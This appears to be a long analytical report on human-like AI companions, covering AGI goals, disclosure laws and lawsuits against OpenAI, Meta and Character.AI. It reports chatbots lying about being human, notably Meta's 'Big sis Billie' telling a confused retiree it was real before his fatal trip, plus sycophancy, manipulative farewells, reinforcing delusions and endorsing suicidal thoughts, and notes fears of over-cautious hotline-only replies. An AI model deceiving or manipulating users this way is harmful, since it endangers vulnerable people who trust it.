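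An AI doesn't need to be more like a person to have superhuman ability in a particular field. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray this caused among mathematicians. A proof's validity depends on its logic, so giving the AI a name, a backstory or a fondness for the reader would not have improved it. Similarly, Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult cases, which test diagnosis rather than bedside manner, while doctors manage about 20% at most.

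Brynjolfsson argues that it is often easier to make a machine superhuman at something new than to match what ordinary people do every day. He also objects to the phrase "human-level" because it puts intelligence on a single scale. A 1970s calculator multiplies better than anyone alive, and a chimpanzee beats people at some kinds of short-term memory. An AGI in the literal sense would solve any problem that any human, animal or machine can solve, and he concludes that it would not be human-like.

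Experiments that change a model's manner but not the model itself also support separating intelligence from human-likeness. Giving GPT-4.5 a character in its prompt raised its share of Turing tests won from under half to over half. Kirk and colleagues made one model cold or intimate by changing a single number, and users found both versions about equally helpful.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) provides weaker evidence from a survey of ordinary use. Replika's users rated their chatbot's sentience and mind more than one standard deviation higher than ChatGPT's users rated theirs. They also felt more emotional trust in it, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in cognitive trust, which concerns a chatbot's competence and reliability. The two groups may have differed before they chose a chatbot.

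Joanne Jang of OpenAI expects models to seem more conscious as they get smarter. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, as they became more capable. But companies were also changing the chatbots' manner during those years, so the finding doesn't show the effect of capability alone. A developer could test Jang's prediction by giving a small model and a large one identical post-training, then asking users how conscious each seemed.

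### Useful features and expectations

An assistant is more useful if it can remember a user's allergies and book her appointments without asking permission at every step. Memory and autonomy are also two of Suleyman's ingredients for seemingly conscious AI. This is the most plausible way for greater capability to make a chatbot seem more like a person, because companies have good reasons to add both features even to an assistant they never meant to seem alive. However, memory made only a modest difference to perceived consciousness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

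What people hear about a chatbot also affects how they experience it. In an experiment published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to the same conversational AI after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who perceived it as caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, according to MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. The effects were stronger with a more sophisticated model. The researchers also found signs of a feedback loop in which the user and the AI reinforced the user's initial belief. Someone who expects kindness may write more warmly and get a warmer reply.

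That experiment used models several generations old, and it concerned motives, while companies mostly advertise intelligence and independence. Later experiments are more relevant. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people see a mind in it and consider it worthy of moral concern. But calling it autonomous also made it seem more sentient, and did more to make AI seem threatening.

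OpenAI's description of its goal as "highly autonomous systems" may lead some people to expect a system that feels, even though the definition concerns only work. The evidence for this effect comes from participants who read short descriptions and didn't use a chatbot, so it might disappear after a week of using one.

It is also uncertain whether such expectations lead to dependence. In another version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues report that people who trusted ChatGPT more at the end of the month-long trial were more emotionally dependent on it, as were those who thought it shared their emotions. But those who thought it recognised their distress and expressed concern socialised slightly more with others. The researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, so dependence may have increased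 trust rather than the reverse.

### What the companies want to build

An AI that did most paid work in a flat, formal tone would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which doesn't include companionship. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which may or may not include social intelligence.

In April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI and more on AI's present effects, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises users broad freedom in how they use OpenAI's products while "avoiding potential corrosive societal effects". He doesn't mention widespread dependence on chatbots, which could be one of those effects.

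Meta's goal is much more intimate. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the most useful AI would be one that "knows us deeply". He expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do all day. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he described a personal agent that works around the clock to improve its user's relationships, health and career. His own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients.

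An agent like that could give people more time with one another, and it doesn't need to claim feelings. But it would know its user's worries and always be available, which people value in companion chatbots. Zuckerberg discusses job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, government tyranny and loss of control over AI at length, but not emotional dependence.

He also argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. The research on flattery undermines this argument, because many of the participants studied by Cheng and colleagues mistook flattering models for objective ones. Billions of people could trust an agent that was bad for some of them in ways they hadn't noticed.

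Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" sounds the least like a person. Suleyman wants systems that solve specific problems within limits, and rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He has also said more clearly than anyone else in the industry that an AI can be capable without seeming like a person. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he calls for AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness".

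But the first application on Suleyman's list is a "perfect and cheap AI companion" for everyone who wants one, alongside medicine and clean energy. It would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, so it is much less specialised than a diagnostic system. *An AI companion for everyone* (Suleyman, 2024) introduced a new version of Microsoft's Copilot and promised that it would adapt to users' mannerisms and give "unwavering support". By 2025 Suleyman wanted companions that would push back in users' best interests and support human connection without replacing it. That is a better aim, since flattery can impair people's judgement. It is also a decision about presentation that Microsoft could have made with a much less capable model.

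### Critics of the goal

Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is about economic power. If companies use AI to automate what workers already do, workers lose their bargaining power and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. The trap is that they may then have no way to improve their position. If companies instead use AI to augment people, helping them do new things, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

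He also thinks imitation is unambitious. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern medicine or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Researchers are still drawn to imitating people because human abilities give them ready-made challenges they know are achievable. Managers like it because they can automate one task at a time and measure the savings.

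Brynjolfsson uses "human-like" to mean able to do what people do, whatever the system's manner. A silent program that replaced every bookkeeper would be an example of the trap. Zuckerberg presents his agent as a tool for invention, not automation, so it would apparently avoid the trap despite being far more intimate than the bookkeeping program. Avoiding the trap therefore doesn't guarantee a less person-like chatbot.

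His distinction still works well for friendship. A chatbot that helps a lonely user write to an old friend augments her social life, while one that takes the friend's place automates part of it. His point about externalities, or harms to people outside a transaction, also applies. When someone drops her friends for a chatbot, they lose her company, and the price of her subscription doesn't reflect that loss.

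Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers who say "AGI" seem to agree on an aim when they don't, hide political choices inside technical definitions, and let what gets built depend on money or luck. They cite, for example, a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They would replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people affected. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

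"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "generality debt" for what developers build up when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. ChatGPT became a confidant for many people partly because it could talk about anything, and OpenAI wrote much of its guidance on emotional reliance after they had started confiding in it. A company building a tool for tax returns would probably have decided earlier what the tool should do when a user mentions her divorce.

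Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether researchers could simply define AGI better. They answer that people want AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. They concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids these problems. The mathematical results of 2026 also make it harder to dismiss the pursuit of very capable AI as hype. Specific goals don't protect users by themselves either, since companion apps have a specific goal and produced some of the most manipulative replies in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

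### A limit on intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two men favour perplexity as the measure and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

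The proposal is meant to keep humanity in control of its future, and it would do little about psychological harm. People became attached to ELIZA, and later to GPT-4o, which was much less capable than the models of late 2026. A limit on superintelligence would not affect such systems. Perplexity would also be the wrong measure for preventing such harm, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how developers then shape its manner. Two chatbots built on the same underlying model could have the same score even if one was formal and the other told users it loved them.

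The second principle could be more relevant. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that society must preserve "individual agency", and a chatbot that users can't bring themselves to leave threatens that. Companies could include tests for emotional reliance or manipulation among the safeguards they have to demonstrate. But such tests would be useful for today's chatbots too, so there is no reason to wait for a threshold to use them.

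### Social skill without disguise

A chatbot with superhuman social skill could make people more dependent on it even if they know what it is. De Freitas and colleagues used a few fixed sentences to keep people chatting, and Kirk and colleagues kept each participant on one setting for the whole month. A more skilful system could work out what keeps a particular user talking and when she is about to leave.

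Suppose half of users prefer a chatbot with relationship-seeking set to 0.2 and the other half prefer 0.8. A company that has to choose one setting might pick 0.5, which suits nobody perfectly. A chatbot that learns each user's preference could give each of them the setting they like best. If people become most attached at that setting, attachment would rise across the group even though the average setting stayed at 0.5. No trial has tested this, but Kirk and colleagues found that engagement and attachment peaked together.

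Some of the relevant skills aren't human. PC Gamer quotes Suleyman as saying that AI is valuable because it is so different from people, "Never tired, infinitely patient". He was arguing against making AI imitate people, but heavy users told Manoli and colleagues that they valued much the same qualities. So a chatbot could become harder to give up as it became less like a person.

Greater social skill could also help users. A good therapist uses her social skill to help clients reach the point where they no longer need her, and a chatbot might learn to notice when a user is withdrawing from friends and tactfully encourage her to go back to them. The University of British Columbia's trial of the chatbot Sam suggests that expressing more empathy than people do isn't enough. The outcome would depend on what the company rewarded in training. A chatbot rewarded for return visits would use its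 skill to bring users back, whereas it might sometimes tell them to log off if it were rewarded for the state of their friendships six months later.

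## Can disclosure rules and lawsuits change the balance?

Companies have little commercial reason to find out whether a chatbot has improved its users' friendships. Lawmakers could give them one, but so far they have mostly taken the simpler step of requiring companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Disclosure helps much more in some cases than in others.

### Two machines that passed as human

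At a conference in May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of Duplex, a phone assistant, booking a haircut. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the woman at the salon gave no sign of realising that she was talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and Google soon promised that Duplex would identify itself. Disclosure fixes almost everything that was wrong with that call, because the woman wanted to fill an appointment and was not going to become attached to the caller.

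Disclosure helped Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, much less. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes his case. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier, had recently become confused and was waiting for a dementia screening. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. It flirted with him, said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed a meeting. He asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!", then gave him an address in New York and a door code. In March 2025, Wongbandue fell while hurrying through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later.

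Meta had put a notice at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, near a blue check mark Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Bue's daughter thinks he would probably have doubted that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. Nobody can be sure, given his confusion, but a label is of little use when the chatbot contradicts it.

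The chatbot didn't break Meta's rules, because the company's internal standards, which were more than 200 pages long, placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people. Two people familiar with the matter told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers because safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Four months after Bue's death, Meta's chatbots were still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter and assuring him that they were real.

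A notice at the start of the conversation would have added little to what was already on Bue's screen. A rule requiring chatbots to tell the truth when someone asks whether they are human would have prohibited the lie. OpenAI and Anthropic have such a rule for their own models, except in role-play the user has requested.

### What the laws require

Two American states have led the way, California with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York with *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. China's rules go furthest, and Yang (2026) describes them in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, an article from the state-run *Beijing Review*.

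| Law | Who is covered | What users must be told | Duty concerning dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from November 2025 | companions that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and hold continuing personal conversations | that they aren't talking to a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours of continuous use | none |
| California, from January 2026 | chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors are always told, and reminded every three hours to take a break | none |
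| EU, from August 2026 | any AI system meant to interact directly with people | that it is AI, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious | none in Article 50 |
| China, from July 2026 | services offering "sustained emotional interaction" | that they are using AI, plus a reminder of the time after two continuous hours | alert users who show signs of excessive dependence; don't obstruct people who want to leave |

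California and New York exempt chatbots that businesses use solely for customer service. China also exempts applications for work, education and scientific research. California's law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, so it could plausibly include ChatGPT, which many people use as a confidant. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could more easily argue that its product is exempt there.

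New York's definition also requires all three of the listed traits, so a company could try to escape the law by stopping its companion from asking unprompted questions about users' emotions. That would be a real change to the design, but a company is unlikely to give up a popular feature just to avoid showing a notice.

California's disclosure rule for adults has a large gap. It applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the legislature didn't explain how to apply that test. A company that openly advertises its companion as AI could argue that no reasonable adult would be misled, so it doesn't have to tell adults anything further. Skadden advises companies to disclose anyway, because users can sue.

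An earlier version of the bill was much stronger. The July draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, and to give all users, including adults, a reminder every three hours, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The final text has no duty on manipulation and limits the regular reminders to known minors, so it mainly regulates what companies disclose rather than how they keep people talking.

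The two state laws do have one requirement that affects what a chatbot does. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many referrals they made. The reports won't include how many people feel unable to close the app.

The penalties vary a lot. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year, which is roughly what Character.AI earned in August 2026. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks the transparency rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans manipulative techniques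 and exploiting people's age or disability when these distort behaviour and cause significant harm. That ban could cover some companion chatbots, but proving significant harm is harder than proving that a notice was missing.

China's rules seem to have changed products quickly. Yang reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's major AI platforms, suspended features that let users create virtual romantic partners, recreate dead relatives or build other custom characters. The rule on leaving also addresses the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues documented. But Yang's article appeared in a state outlet the month the rules began, so it can't show how consistently regulators enforce them or whether users are better off. Users who had long confided in a custom companion may have lost it with little warning.

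In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress that October, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

### Do reminders help people who already know?

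Most people who are attached to a chatbot know that it is software, but Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, argues that reminding them is still useful. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says that people can know they are using AI and still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process.

Reminding users that they are talking to AI could plausibly help, but the existing evidence is not encouraging. People who knew this still felt less lonely in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, still grew attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and were still swayed by flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, these experiments tested what people knew, not what happens when a message interrupts a conversation. An interruption could still get some users to stop chatting and go to bed, even if it told them nothing new.

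Few users would see New York's repeated reminders, because the first repeat comes after three hours of continuous use. Character.AI users average two hours a day, so even someone who spent that time in one sitting would see only one notice a day, at the start, and would probably soon stop reading it. The heaviest users, such as the Hungarian patient who talked to a chatbot for several hours a day before becoming psychotic, would see more. But a notice from the company may not persuade someone who believes that her chatbot can read her thoughts.

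Reminders might also hurt some people. A user who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else learns nothing from a message that it isn't human, and the message may remind her that she is alone. China's rule creates this risk most directly, because it alerts users who show signs of excessive dependence that AI generated the content, which they probably already know. A message that suggested calling a relative or gave a helpline number would at least offer these users something to do.

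Regulators could answer much of this cheaply with an experiment. Operators already have to show these notices, so regulators could have them randomly assign willing adults to one of three versions: one that mentions AI, one that only suggests a break, and one that suggests contacting a particular friend. After a few months, researchers could compare how long people talked, how lonely they were and whether the notices upset them. Lawmakers in New York and California chose their wording and three-hour intervals without such evidence.

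### What the lawsuits allege

A lawsuit can challenge a chatbot's design as well as what the company discloses about it. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that ChatGPT was safe. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and the reinforcement of delusions.

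The states cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users, raises engagement and builds dependency. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage long conversations, and that the chatbot sometimes discouraged children from telling their families what they had told it (Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

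These are largely consumer protection cases, a type of claim that had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Such cases appeal to states because they can focus on what a company told the public. But that focus also limits what these cases can achieve, since a company that advertised a chatbot as safer than it is can correct this by changing the advertisement without changing the chatbot. Arizona's case could have a larger effect because it also challenges the design.

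Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The state alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT contributes to addiction among young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026). It wants damages and an end to practices it calls deceptive and dangerous. Kentucky had sued Character.AI earlier in the year, partly over its human-like design. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls that suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

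An investigation that began in June could reveal more than any of these complaints. New York's Letitia James, on behalf of 42 attorneys general, demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI's A/B tests might show whether the company knew that a particular kind of warmth kept vulnerable people talking. Outsiders have so far had to infer this from leaks and experiments on other chatbots.

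Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of cases. In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a group of them be coordinated, so that one court can handle the issues they share while each case keeps its own facts. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed them or their relatives by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. One case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states, and expect them to join the group.

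Some of these complaints focus on attachment. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o collected intimate information about the plaintiff's worsening mental state and used it "to keep him hooked". It also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Some of them rest on firmer ground than others.

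| Allegation | What is known | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable | OpenAI has admitted this about GPT-4o | that it did so knowingly |
| OpenAI used agreeableness to increase engagement | OpenAI tracked return visits and released an update that users in tests came back to more often | that it accepted harm to users as the price |
| ChatGPT imitates emotion to make people dependent | relationship-seeking chatbots caused mild attachment in a trial | that OpenAI intended dependence, or that imitated emotion injured these plaintiffs |
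| ChatGPT caused deaths and psychosis | some people had crises during long conversations with it | that they would otherwise have been well |

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading" age-based protections, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also wants policies that apply to the whole industry, not just one company.

In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes that its chatbot caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The second point matters because a jury has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. The first is less persuasive than it sounds, because a chatbot could recommend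 a helpline 100 times and still become the boy's closest confidant between recommendations. The court will therefore have to look at the whole record.

OpenAI makes a different argument in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. The widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a defense. Her case has little to do with users' attachment to chatbots, but a ruling on the First Amendment could affect all the other cases.

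A federal judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that a case about a murder and suicide should be halted because a similar one was under way in a state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling is procedural and doesn't indicate who will win.

### Product or speech?

American law treats defective products differently from harmful words. The buyer of a ladder that collapses can usually sue its maker without showing that anyone was careless, but a reader left in despair by a novel almost certainly can't sue the novelist. A chatbot is a manufactured product that consists largely of words, so the outcome of a lawsuit against its maker depends heavily on whether the court treats it more like the ladder or the novel.

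The leading decision comes from Florida resident Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. She alleged, among other defects, that the app's human-like character led him to read too much into its messages. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that the court accepted product liability claims at this stage. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to human-likeness. Failing to check a user's age is clearly a matter of design, but a message like "please come home to me" both expresses an idea and results from decisions about how the character should behave.

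Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman finds this reasoning baffling and expects that the company's lawyers saw it as an invitation to try the argument again later.

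The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed the trial judge's opinion that a chatbot may be a defective product, as *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. The article contrasts that opinion with *Walters*, a defamation case in which the court treated ChatGPT's output much as it would a publisher's words. Plaintiffs can cite the trial judge's opinion, but neither they nor the companies have a binding ruling on the question.

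### Which measures change the incentive?

A company can comply fully with New York's law and still choose whichever version of its companion chatbot brings the most people back. The fine is for leaving out the notice, and showing one costs almost nothing. The same is true of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's disclosure duty. These laws work reasonably well against chatbots passing as human when users are paying attention, but they don't reduce the profit from users' attachment.

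China's ban on obstructing users who try to leave is different because it removes a tactic. It could even eliminate the cliffhanger, which companies have little commercial reason to drop. California's abandoned duty on manipulative engagement would have worked similarly and covered more tactics, although it would have left companies and courts much room to dispute what "reasonable steps" meant.

Lawsuits can make it expensive for companies to foster attachment, but only in extreme cases. A family that has lost a child has a reason to sue and may find a lawyer, but someone who feels a bit sad on Friday evenings because she can't talk to her chatbot until Monday has no claim worth bringing, even if millions of others feel the same. Companies facing suits over deaths will therefore concentrate on suicide, psychosis and children. OpenAI did this in its answer to the states, as did Character.AI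 when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Both changes may prevent serious harm while leaving the typical adult's chatbot as endearing as before.

Even so, the lawsuits appear to have affected business decisions more than the disclosure laws have. Legal trouble scared off Character.AI's investors before any court had found the company liable. For a much larger company, the cost of settling a few dozen cases may be small compared with the revenue from users who can't bring themselves to leave. A broad ruling that human-like design can be a defect would change that by exposing the company to claims from many more people.

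Regulators could also require companies to measure and report how many users show signs of heavy emotional reliance, and how that number changes after a major update. But this would penalise companies that counted honestly if the public blamed whichever company reported the highest figure, so an outside auditor would have to set the counting method.

### Objections from industry and free-speech advocates

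Companies object that state-by-state rules are costly and slow innovation. Meta supported a federal ban on state regulation of AI, which failed in Congress. The objection is somewhat persuasive for small companies, since a start-up with ten employees needs the same legal advice as Meta. It is much less persuasive against current disclosure laws, which require a few lines of text and a procedure for emergencies.

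OpenAI's preference for rules that cover the whole industry is more convincing, even if it is self-serving. A company that is alone in toning down its chatbot risks losing users to its rivals. OpenAI had this worry after releasing GPT-5. A common rule removes that risk, but a judgment against one company may not.

Free-speech advocates have a more basic objection, that the First Amendment limits how far the government can regulate what chatbots say. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two established doctrines: Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves, and companies have a right to make expressive choices, which Barthold thinks include those made in training a model. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, makes the slightly narrower claim that many chatbot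 outputs are protected. If they are right, American courts would probably strike down a law forbidding a companion chatbot to say "I love you" to an adult who wants to hear it.

Liability could also make chatbots worse. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, warns that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their models can discuss, starting with some of the information people find most useful. A company afraid of lawsuits might have its chatbot answer any mention of sadness with only a hotline number, the kind of cold reply that defenders of human-like chatbots fear.

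These are good reasons for courts to target particular practices rather than warmth in general. They are weaker reasons to let a chatbot lie to someone who asks whether he is talking to a person, or press a user to stay after she has said goodbye. Adults choose to talk to companion chatbots, and a rule that lets them stop whenever they want protects that choice.
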